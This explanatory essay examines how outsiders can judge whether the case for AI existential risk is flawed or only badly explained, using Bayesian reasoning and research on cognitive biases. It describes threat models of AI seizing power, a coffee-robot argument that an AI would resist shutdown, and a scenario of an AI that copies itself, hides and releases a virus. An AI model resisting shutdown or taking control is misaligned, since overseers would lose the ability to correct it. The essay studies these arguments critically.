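# Telling a flawed argument from a badly explained one: how outsiders judge the case for AI risk

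## What an outsider has to decide

The AI risk case is the body of argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Researchers, philosophers and some AI developers have made it in many versions, in books, papers and blog posts. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) listed the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament among the places discussing it. Most of those who must now act on the case are outsiders who did not help to build it, such as funders, reviewers, forecasters, officials and researchers from other fields. Many of them read it, are unconvinced, and have to work out whether the argument is wrong or badly explained.

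### The case in outline

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts outlines the case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI in three steps, drawing on her reading and many conversations with people who believe it. First, if people build AI more capable than the most capable human, it will probably have goals, because systems that pursue goals are worth money and because training may produce them even where nobody intends it. Second, those goals will probably be bad by human standards, because nobody knows how to specify human values or reliably give a machine any particular goal, and because most goals give a system a reason to gather resources and control. Third, systems with bad goals and superhuman ability would take control of the future from humans, either quickly, perhaps by improving themselves, or slowly, by accumulating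 power. The result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

Grace wrote this down to look for holes in it. She found quite a few, and still concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern, though she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. There are other versions of the case: the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has set it out as numbered premises, and AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument much like Grace's as one of the ten.

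### Sound arguments and faulty ones

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example that is valid but unsound because its premises are false: all toasters are made of gold, all gold things are time-travel devices, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices.

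Some versions of the AI risk case are plainly valid. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses one with two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. It follows that AI systems will destroy humanity, so any dispute has to be about the premises. The paper Svarc comments on considers the next few thousand years, so a reader who rejects a premise because they take "will" to mean "will this century" is rejecting a much stronger claim than the argument makes.

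Grace's steps are looser, because Grace claims only that each is likely. A conclusion that depends on several likely steps can still be unlikely. If three steps each have a 70% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all three hold is 34%. The conclusion to test is therefore a claim about the size of the risk, such as that it is too large to ignore, rather than a flat prediction of doom.

An argument can disappoint a reader in three different ways. Suppose some friends are thinking of seeing the late film on a Sunday, and one of them objects.

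- A **flawed argument** still has a false or unsupported premise, or an invalid step, when stated as well as it can be. The friend says that the film ends at half past ten and the last train leaves at ten, so they would all be stranded. Nothing could be clearer, but the last train leaves at eleven.
- A **poorly communicated argument** is one whose text omits, blurs or scatters premises that its authors hold and could defend. "We can't go, it's Sunday" sounds like piety. In fact the friend knows that the Sunday trains stop early, has the timetable to prove it, and forgot that the others always drive.
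- An **underspecified argument** is too vague to refute, because its defenders have not settled which premises they rely on. "Getting home will be a nightmare," says the friend, who blames the trains, then (on learning of a later train) the walk from the station, then the weather.

Defenders of the case for AI risk can switch between several arguments when challenged. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) recounts that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* combined a worry about misaligned goals with the hypothesis of a sudden jump in AI ability. Later writers, including Grace, dropped the jump and kept the worry about goals. Others proposed risks that don't involve misaligned goals. Having several arguments is not a fault in itself, and a defender who keeps to one has a specified argument, which may be right or wrong. The problem arises when a defender answers an objection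 to the sudden jump by switching to the gradual version, then answers an objection to the gradual version by switching back.

Whether an argument is clear doesn't depend on whether it is sound. The friend could give the right train times in plain words, so that the argument had neither fault, or mutter "it's Sunday" while relying on last year's timetable, so that it had both. A commenter made the same point about AI after Logan Zoellner's post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* asked for arguments that fit into a sentence or two, on the ground that every extra step is another chance of error. The commenter replied that an argument with many necessary premises does not become more likely to be right because its author leaves some of them out. That seems right. A short statement can hide weak steps, and a long one may only be spelling out what another reader would have taken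 for granted.

Unclear wording can also hide whether an argument is valid. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the King and Queen are visiting dignitaries, visiting dignitaries is always boring, and so the King and Queen are doing something boring. The argument is valid only if the first premise means that the King and Queen are on a visit to some dignitaries.

Grace found the same kind of trouble in the word "goal-directed". Commercial pressure may favour systems that are weakly goal-directed, such as a household robot that follows a huge number of if-then rules and reliably tidies the house without ever looking for a cleverer way to do it. But the claim that most goals are dangerous depends on a much stronger sense, in which a system always does whatever scores highest on one consistent measure of outcomes, and so has a use for every resource it can get. Defenders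 can clear this up by stating a single meaning that makes both steps true, if they have one in mind. If each step is true only in its own sense, the argument is invalid, and explaining it better won't help.

She also went through the outline replacing AI systems with corporations. Most of it still read naturally, and it concluded that corporations will take the future away from humans, which few people expect. A defender may answer that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to do this, or that the people who make them up can rein them in. Grace wrote that the argument then has to include those differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. Her substitution shows that the outline is incomplete, but not whether defenders had the missing premise in mind all along.

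### When a test tells the faults apart

A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause fever. Richards Heuer uses this example in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter he wrote for intelligence analysts at the CIA, to explain that evidence is "diagnostic" only if it changes the relative likelihood of the explanations under consideration. He advises analysts to ask how probable each item of evidence would be under every hypothesis, instead of collecting whatever fits the one they favour.

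The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states that evidence supports one hypothesis over another if and only if the evidence is more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. The absolute size of the probabilities doesn't matter, so a result with a 60% chance under one hypothesis and a 20% chance under the other provides the same support as a result with chances of 3% and 1%.

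Suppose, purely for illustration, that an outsider faced with an unclear text starts at even odds that its argument is sound.

| What the outsider learns | Probability if sound | Probability if not sound | Chance that it is sound, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| The text is unclear | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Informed defenders give no clear answer to a direct objection | 0.2 | 0.7 | about 18% |

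Multiplying each probability for the unclear text by the starting 0.5 gives 0.30 and 0.40, so the chance that the argument is sound is 0.30 out of 0.70, or 43%. Unclear writing is common whether or not the argument is good, so finding it changes the outsider's estimate very little. A failed answer is much less likely if the argument is sound (0.2) than if it is flawed (0.7), so it lowers the chance of soundness from 43% to about 18%. A good answer would have raised it to 67%, so the question was worth asking because the outsider would have learned something from either reply.

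The calculation depends on several assumptions. It starts from even odds for convenience, but an outsider who began at 80% would end at 46%, and one who began at 20% would end at 5%. The 0.2 is fair only if the people answering know the argument and understand the objection, since a confused volunteer might fail to answer however good the argument is. "Not sound" covers underspecified arguments as well as flawed ones, so an outsider can't tell from the low final figure whether defenders hold a false premise or have never settled on one.

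Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, given whether the argument is sound, the clarity of the text is unrelated to how well its defenders answer. But people who write badly may also answer badly. An outsider who infers from the muddled text that the defenders are poor explainers might put the chance that they would give no clear answer, even if their argument were sound, at 0.5 instead of 0.2. The outsider's final probability that the argument is sound should then be 35%, not 18%.

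Zoellner made an allowance of this kind in the other direction. He regarded most of the weaker arguments for AI catastrophe as rephrasings of one another, so he gave them one bit of evidence between them, which means a single doubling of the odds. (He put the effect at a rise from 13% to 30%. Doubling the odds actually takes 13% to 23%.)

### An unsupported conclusion and a false one

Even if the outsider does all this and decides that the argument fails, its conclusion may still be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example: all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, therefore John Paul II is a pope. The reasoning is invalid, because plenty of people who live there are not popes, but the conclusion was correct.

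Heuer makes the same distinction between unproven hypotheses, for which there is no evidence, and disproved ones, against which there is positive evidence. He warns that an analyst who sees no sign of deception by an opponent should not rule it out, because competent deception leaves few signs. He would keep an unproven hypothesis under consideration at least until analysts have searched systematically for evidence and found none.

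Much of the published criticism of the AI risk case holds that it is unproven. One influential version of the case, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call the Problem of Power-Seeking in *Artificial Intelligence*, holds that under certain assumptions advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in pursuit of whatever goals they have. It depends on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that power is useful for so many different goals that agents will tend to want it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that none of the leading defences of that thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes two earlier critics, Gallow and Thorstad, as primarily negative, in that they find a lack of support for the power-seeking claim but do not offer a comprehensive case against it.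 Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

Grace gives some idea of what positive evidence against the conclusion might be. For nearly every gap in the argument, she sketches a world in which the gap turns out to matter, such as one where AI systems trained to care about what people care about "usually pretty much do". Finding that we live in such a world would count against the conclusion itself, whereas the gap alone only removes a reason to believe it.

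So what should an outsider believe once the argument has gone? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

They had in mind reports that declare a risk negligible. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and disaster has a one in a thousand chance of following if it is, then the overall chance is about one in a million. They note that when an argument puts the risk very high, doubt about it lowers the estimate instead. If the argument has the table's 18% chance of being sound, and the chance of catastrophe is, again for illustration, 50% if it is sound and 5% if it is not, the overall chance is about 13%.

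Nearly a third of that total comes from the 5%, the one number the failed argument doesn't affect. People disagree widely about it. Zoellner fell back on a prediction market's forecasts. One of his commenters granted that both the arguments for doom and those for survival were incomplete or bad, and started from about 50% for lack of evidence either way. An outsider who concludes that an argument fails may still have to decide what this number should be.

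The difference between the two verdicts matters for governments. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk does far more harm than wrongly taking one seriously, so the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who would dismiss it. On this view, a lack of proof is a poor reason for a ministry to ignore the risk. But anyone could then demand attention by naming a big enough disaster, however far-fetched. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are very far from tiny. This only partly meets the objection, because some of those estimates come from the people whose argument the outsider is trying to assess.

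A funder's decision is narrower. When Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors in 2012, he was judging an organisation as well as a thesis. Funding people who cannot answer objections may be a poor use of money even if their conclusion is true. The kind of fault also affects what is worth paying for next. If the argument is only badly explained, a funder can commission a better statement of it. But a better statement of a flawed argument would mostly make the flaw easier to see, so it would be more useful to pay for research into whether the conclusion has any independent support.

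## Why people who understand an argument explain it badly

People who know a subject well are poor judges of what a newcomer needs to hear, even when they have money at stake. This is a problem for a funder who wants a better statement of the AI risk case, because the funder will probably turn to the people who know it best.

### The curse of knowledge

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether people who know an answer can work out what others would think without it. They gave 51 business students reports on eight companies, with earnings figures up to 1979, and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students then read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. The formula for the curse of knowledge has one unknown, w:

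guess = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (first group's average prediction)

A student with w = 0 ignores the extra information completely, and one with w = 1 assumes that everybody has it. If the first group predicted $3.00, the company earned $4.00 and an informed student guessed that the first group had predicted $3.40, w would be 0.4. On average, the informed students' guesses leaned towards the actual earnings. Another 31 students guessed the first group's average without seeing the 1980 figures, and their guesses did not lean that way, so the knowledge seems to have caused the error.

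One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report on it mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Camerer and colleagues point out that this remark stands out only because it explains the 1980 result, which the first group had not seen. A student who knows the result might still assume that any careful reader would add back the 30 cents and predict about $3.67. An author, who already knows the conclusion, can make the same mistake by assuming that a half-sentence in the second chapter has prepared readers for it.

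Thirteen of the informed students learned the right answer after every guess, but they were no more accurate than 19 who did not. Two groups of nine students bought and sold an asset that paid out the first group's average prediction, so anyone swayed by the actual earnings stood to lose money. Their bias was about half as large. Camerer and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the less biased traders, who bid and traded slightly more often than the rest. An essay with one author has no less biased participants to correct it, and the people keenest to write about a subject are not necessarily the ones who best foresee a reader's confusion.

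These were small groups guessing numbers, which is very different from explaining an argument. But writers rarely get feedback as exact as a correct answer after every attempt. Camerer and colleagues concluded that the curse of knowledge makes expertise hard to pass on and leads experts to see less need to pass it on, because they think others already share it.

Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral study at Stanford is a more vivid example. She gave some participants, the "tappers", a list of 25 well-known songs such as "Happy Birthday", and asked each to tap the rhythm of one on a table for a listener to identify. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, which quotes a popular account of the study, listeners identified three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5%. Another page called *Tappers and Listeners* gives the tappers' forecast as 50%. The tappers' overestimate matters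 more than the listeners' poor score, since anyone would find the task hard. Most people know the study only from retellings, and published replications are hard to find, so the exact figures deserve less trust than their fame suggests.

Someone tapping out a song hears the tune in their head whether or not the taps fit it, so they may tap the wrong rhythm without noticing. The listener would look equally blank whether the rhythm was right or wrong. An author who hears "I don't follow" similarly has trouble telling whether the text left something out or the argument was wrong.

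### The illusion of transparency

People also overestimate how much others can tell about what they are thinking and feeling. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998), in *The illusion of transparency*, showed this in three sets of studies, on lying, disgust and alarm. According to the psychology blog You Are Not So Smart (2010), about half the liars in the lying study thought they had been caught, but only about a quarter had been. Gilovich and his co-authors think that people start from their own vivid experience and don't adjust enough for the fact that others don't share it.

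The effect has held up in later experiments. People who tasted several drinks, one of them very unpleasant, overestimated how many observers would pick out the bad one from their faces. People who read true and false memories aloud overestimated how many of the audience would identify them as the liar. When the experimenters made the task easier, though, participants distinguished lies from true statements to some extent.

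Most of this research concerns feelings that people would rather hide, whereas an author is trying to be understood. In a closer case, Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences overestimated how well their partners had grasped them. A further study showed that the curse of knowledge wasn't the whole explanation. An author may therefore both assume that readers already know the background and feel that the meaning has come across when it hasn't.

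Showing the draft to a colleague may not reveal either mistake. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* describes four experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar, in which participants read about a conversation that ended with an ambiguous remark. Participants who had information suggesting that the speaker was being sarcastic tended to think the listener would hear the sarcasm too, even though the listener didn't have that information. A colleague who already knows what the author means can easily read the missing premise into the text.

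Sincerity can add to the overconfidence. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* cites a meta-analysis that found that people overrate their ability to convince others when telling the truth, but not their ability to lie. One explanation is that people think telling the truth is simple but know that lying takes effort.

### Skipped steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute and one of the best-known defenders of the AI risk case, argues in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (22 October 2007) that speakers habitually underestimate how many steps separate what a listener already accepts from what the speaker wants to show. He calls this number of steps the "inferential distance", and says speakers go back one step when they need to go back two or more.

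Yudkowsky gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution to a member of the public as "the simplest explanation". A scientist who knows the history of physics from Newton to Einstein may find that nearly decisive. To someone without that background, it is a mildly interesting remark, and the biologist seems oddly excited about it. Yudkowsky recommends starting from something the audience accepts and laying out every step from there.

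He traces the habit to prehistory, when people lived in bands of at most 200 and shared almost all their background knowledge, so a speaker was seldom more than one step ahead of a listener. This is a guess, and the habit may have a more ordinary cause, such as optimism about how long an explanation will take. Experiments on the curse of knowledge support the claim that speakers misjudge listeners, whatever the cause, but they did not measure the number of steps in an argument.

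A skipped step looks to the listener exactly like a missing premise. Take the claim that a robot built to fetch coffee would resist being switched off:

1. The robot's goal is to fetch coffee.
2. It knows that it can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off.
3. It tries to prevent anything that it knows would stop it from reaching its goal.
4. So it will try to prevent people from switching it off.

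A writer who has known this argument for years may state only its first premise and its conclusion, leaving out the steps between. The shortened argument is invalid, and a newcomer may reasonably object that a coffee machine has no survival instinct. The writer never assumed that it had one, and finds the objection silly.

Yudkowsky himself compresses the argument in his essay "AGI Ruin" (2022). He gives the second line as "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead" and leaves the third implicit in the phrase "consequentialist reasoning", which means roughly choosing actions by their expected results. Readers who know the phrase will fill in the step.

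The short version left out the premise that most needed a defence. Restoring it makes the argument valid but also gives the listener something to dispute. Grace's rule-following household robot, for example, might satisfy the first two lines but not the third.

### An author who gave up on order

"AGI Ruin" is unusual because its author, Yudkowsky, admits that it is badly written. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. Yudkowsky says he has several times failed to write a well-organised list of reasons why it would kill everyone. He explains that readers have different ideas about why humanity would survive, so they want different points dealt with first, and some become loudly upset when he starts elsewhere. He published "a poorly organized list of individual rants", 43 of them, because the alternative was to publish nothing.

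Yudkowsky knew that his readers had different starting points, so the curse of knowledge doesn't fully explain the problem with his list. He had to put his points in one order for every reader. An essay can't start with each reader's own doubt, as a conversation can, so it has to start with one that many readers don't have.

He did skip some steps, and said so. The essay assumes that readers already know two ideas and why they are true: "orthogonality", the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence. He writes that anyone who doesn't needs a different introduction. That is fair warning, but philosophers still dispute instrumental convergence, and an outsider may have come to check the very claims that a specialist treats as background.

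Other people tried to present the argument better. One reader wrote *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* because the original was longer and less organised than they wanted, and sorted its points under headings such as why AI alignment is hard. A supporter who had often cited the essay later listed ten points covering "the basics", since Yudkowsky had concentrated on open technical problems. A reader was able to sort the essay's points, which suggests that at least part of the disorder was in the presentation. Sorting them gives little evidence about whether they are true or which of them the conclusion needs.

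Some gaps in explanations of AI risk may be deliberate. Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that some details that would make the case more persuasive are too dangerous to publish.

### When the author doesn't understand it either

The cases so far involve an author who understands the argument but explains it badly. People also overestimate their own understanding, and when an author has done so, unclear writing may be a sign of an unclear argument.

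People often overestimate how well they understand the way things work, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, flush toilets and sewing machines. After writing detailed, step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, participants rated their understanding lower. Many had apparently mistaken familiarity with a device for knowledge of how it works, and noticed only when they had to explain it. The drop was much smaller, or absent, when the task was to recall facts such as capital cities, describe a procedure or retell the plot of a film. People seem to judge fairly well whether they can tell a story, perhaps because they have often tried.

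An argument with several premises is more like a sewing machine than a film plot, because each part may be familiar while the connections between them are hazy. The participants were not specialists, though, and someone who has defended an argument for twenty years has had many chances to find the gaps in it. But explaining it to people who already agree may never expose a missing connection, because they will supply it themselves or not notice that it is missing.

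How much an unclear text should lower an outsider's confidence in its argument depends on which of these illusions made it unclear. In the earlier illustration, unclear writing lowered the chance that the argument was sound from 50% to 43%. The curse of knowledge should affect writers with good and bad arguments about equally, so if it were the only cause of unclear writing, the chance would stay at 50%. But suppose that many unclear writers have not worked out their own arguments, so that the probability of unclear writing is 0.5 when the argument is sound and 0.9 when it is not. The chance that the argument is sound then falls to about 36%.

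"AGI Ruin" fits either account. Yudkowsky develops many of its points at length, which is hard to do without understanding them. But he could not put them in an order that would show which ones depend on which. He attributes this to differences among his readers, and he may be right, though an author who had never worked out how the points fit together might well give the same explanation.

### Blaming the listener

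Lee Ross and Andrew Ward (1996) described naive realism, which makes authors less likely to recheck an argument when their explanation of it fails. People tend to believe that they see the world as it is, and that any reasonable person with the same information would see it the same way. When someone disagrees, they conclude that the person is uninformed, biased, or unwilling or unable to reason properly. Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky connect naive realism with the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice us. In both cases, people assume that others share their point of view.

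None of the three conclusions gives the author a reason to re-examine the argument. If the listener is uninformed, the author only needs to explain it again, perhaps with a new story (reviewers of a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote complained about its parables). If the listener is irrational or biased, there is no point in explaining. Yudkowsky described this mistake in 2007, when he had his biologist decide that non-scientists are just idiots. Yet in "AGI Ruin" he writes that anyone who thinks he is demanding a stricter kind of alignment than he is "has failed at reading comprehension", and predicts that people will "rationalize" reasons to reject one of his comparisons, though he also says that some of his analysis is certain to be mistaken. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that defenders of the case blamed disagreement on their critics' lack of rationality.

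Sometimes the listener really is ignorant or biased, of course. The trouble is that the author reaches this diagnosis before looking for any other.

A discussion beneath the essay shows how that can happen even among people who accept much of the case. Yudkowsky had argued that somebody must use powerful AI to carry out a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous system. One commenter asked why safety researchers had said so little about this, and suggested that some treated the subject as a game while others were too anxious to sound respectable. Another replied that many researchers expect AI to advance gradually, with plenty of warning and no project far ahead of the rest. If they are right, a pivotal act is unnecessary, and they had little reason to discuss it.

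## Why readers misjudge unfamiliar arguments

Authors who blame their readers are sometimes right. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is an early account of how readers go wrong, based on decades of psychology experiments. Yudkowsky noted that nobody had yet run experiments on how people think about human extinction. Researchers have since surveyed opinion on AI risk, but most of the evidence still concerns subjects such as flight insurance and the death penalty. Some of the errors make the case for AI risk look weaker than it is, some make it look stronger, and several can do either, depending on the reader.

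### Claims that sound absurd

The claim that machines may kill everyone sounds like the plot of a film or a doomsday sermon, and some people dismiss it for that reason alone. This makes the case look worse than it is, because they never reach its premises. Yudkowsky thinks the phrase "end of the world" leads people to treat a forecast like a myth or a novel, as if forecasting took no expertise. He writes that people who would be outraged by a proposal to destroy Paris will discuss human extinction calmly. He offers this as his own observation, not as an experimental result.

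He also recalls the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to build a weapon. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, replied "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate. The story shows that an excellent physicist can wrongly dismiss a strange idea in his own field, but not how often this happens, because people rarely retell the cases where the dismissal was right.

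A reader who knows only that somebody is predicting the end of the world can reasonably start by thinking it unlikely, because many people have made such predictions on poor grounds. But it is a mistake to dismiss this prediction without examining how it differs from the others. The record of failed predictions is also less informative than it seems, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. The failures are evidence against the methods behind them, but they are weak evidence about how often extinction threatens.

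Experience can mislead readers in the same direction. Yudkowsky cites research on people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. Readers may likewise discount the risk of human extinction because nobody remembers one.

Films can make readers take AI risk more or less seriously. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films almost as if they were a historical precedent, which would make an AI catastrophe seem more likely. But the films also make the subject easy to laugh at. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and one said the top misconception was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Grace's outline of the case for AI risk doesn't require AI to be conscious or to hate humans, so rejecting the film scenario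 does not amount to rejecting that case.

### Text that is hard to read

Psychologists call how easily people take in information "processing fluency", and people tend to mistake it for a sign of truth. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance.

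If people also doubt long arguments that are hard to read, badly written versions of the AI risk case will seem weaker than they are, and polished versions will seem stronger, as will a polished rebuttal. This is very uncertain, because a faintly printed sentence about a Chilean town is not much like a disorganised essay. Readers who can't follow an essay have a better reason to withhold belief, since they can't check it.

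Obscurity can also impress people. In *The Guru Effect*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2010) argues that readers of intellectual gurus too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". When a passage makes no sense to a reader who trusts the author's brilliance, the reader is more likely to decide that it is too deep to take in at once than that it is nonsense. Sperber argues that the effect can reinforce itself once it spreads through a population, for instance when admirers see one another admiring the text and take that as a further reason to look for depth in it.

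The guru effect, in which readers mistake obscurity for depth, makes the case for AI risk look stronger, but only to readers who already trust the people making it. A stranger may mark down "AGI Ruin" for its disorder, while an admirer of Yudkowsky takes the disorder as a sign of how much he knows. An admirer can check for this effect by trying to write down what a difficult passage claims. If they can't, their respect for the passage comes from their trust in the author.

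### Vivid stories

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 88 students. She was outspoken, had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When the students ranked several statements about her by probability, 89% put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This is the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so for any two statements A and B:

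P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Professional forecasters did much the same. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. In a study by other researchers, business students about to visit Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for terrorism insurance on the whole trip, including the flights.

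A detailed scenario in which a company trains an AI system that copies itself, hides and then releases a virus may seem likelier than the bare claim that people could lose control of AI, although the claim covers that scenario and every other route to the same result. Yudkowsky admits to a related mistake. He once put a 90% chance on somebody developing artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018, and by 2008 thought this "complete gibberish".

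Detail can also make the case for AI risk look weaker. Yudkowsky points out that a reassurance that depends on five claims all being true sounds more convincing than it should. And a reader who notices that a scenario is far-fetched may conclude that the general claim is too. This makes it hard for defenders to explain exactly how AI would kill people, because a specific answer will almost certainly be wrong in its details and a general one sounds evasive.

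Vivid scenarios may have the most effect on people who have barely thought about a subject, as many outsiders have barely thought about AI risk. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised simulations, made with AI, of two long-term risks, one concerning science funding and the other satellite cybersecurity. Both risks felt closer to people who had gone through a simulation than to those who had read a scenario written by an expert, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Attitudes to policy moved by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding. One possible reason is that people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. But the experiments did not cover AI risk, and a danger can feel closer without seeming more likely.

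A Harvard survey fits this pattern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after a talk and debate about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. But newcomers also had the most to learn, so the survey can't show whether they were swept along or heard a good argument for the first time. The audience had also chosen to attend, and its median estimate was already 50% beforehand.

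The experts in Field's study were harder to persuade. He randomly assigned each of them one of four readings, including a vivid account of near-term AI and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, and found no clear difference in the readings' effects. Only about twenty people were left in each group by then, so he could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Evidence against what a reader already believes

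Readers who already have an opinion tend to be harder on evidence against it. The best-known demonstration is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with strong views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student then went through the following steps:

1. The student read the result of a study on whether the death penalty deters murder, and reported any change of mind on a scale from −8 to 8. The researchers had invented the study.
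2. The student read about the study's methods, along with criticisms of them, and rated how well done and how convincing the study was.
3. The student wrote an explanation of these ratings and again reported any change of mind.
4. The student repeated the whole procedure with a second invented study, which used a different method and reached the opposite result.

Everyone therefore read one study on each side. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reprints the results and adds a replication with 118 people recruited online.

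| Average rating | 1979: supporters | 1979: opponents | Replication: supporters | Replication: opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change of mind about the death penalty after both | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Each group found the study on its own side more convincing, which psychologists call biased assimilation. Each group also reported attitude polarisation, meaning that its views ended up further from the other group's, although both had read the same mixed evidence.

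In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs and tried harder to refute them, which is likely why they judged them weaker. Yudkowsky concludes from such research that people who know more about faulty reasoning may be slower to change their minds, because they can find something wrong with any argument they dislike.

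Biased assimilation has held up better than polarisation. The 1979 finding of polarisation relied on people's own reports of how their minds had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation in such reports. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication has found it when measuring attitudes directly before and after people read the evidence. Kuhn and Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that people occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

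The original study also had no comparison group, since all 48 students read both sides. Guess and Coppock corrected this by randomly assigning nearly 700 people to read different pairs of reports on the death penalty, some favourable, some unfavourable and some inconclusive. Both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence. On a seven-point scale, belief that the death penalty deters crime was about one point higher among people who read two favourable reports than among those who read two unfavourable ones. Across this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information.

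So people can call a study weak and still be moved by it. This can be rational. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. They also think any given study is equally likely to be sound, and so to find the truth, or worthless, with a result as random as a coin toss. If a study finds no deterrence, the reader should give it only a 17% chance of being sound, compared with 64% if it had found deterrence. The reader is harder on the unwelcome study simply because it contradicts what they had good reason to believe. But it should still lower their confidence in deterrence from 90% to 75%.

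Biased assimilation affects both sides of the debate over AI risk. An engineer who regards AI as an ordinary tool will look hard for holes in an argument that it could take over, and a committed defender of that argument will look just as hard for holes in the engineer's reply. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments on political opinion and found about as much of this bias in liberals as in conservatives. An outsider's harsh verdict is therefore weak evidence of a flaw if the outsider already disagreed with the conclusion. Outsiders may also rate an argument poorly even though it changed their minds, so it helps to ask how probable they think the conclusion is before and after reading, as well as how good they think the argument is.

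In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) told people to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This did more than telling people to be fair to reduce their bias toward evidence that supported their existing views. A reviewer of the case for AI risk could similarly ask whether they would have accepted an equally good argument that AI is safe.

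### Careers and money

People who build AI for a living have an incentive to believe it is safe. Field's survey comes closest to testing whether this affects their judgement. He asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

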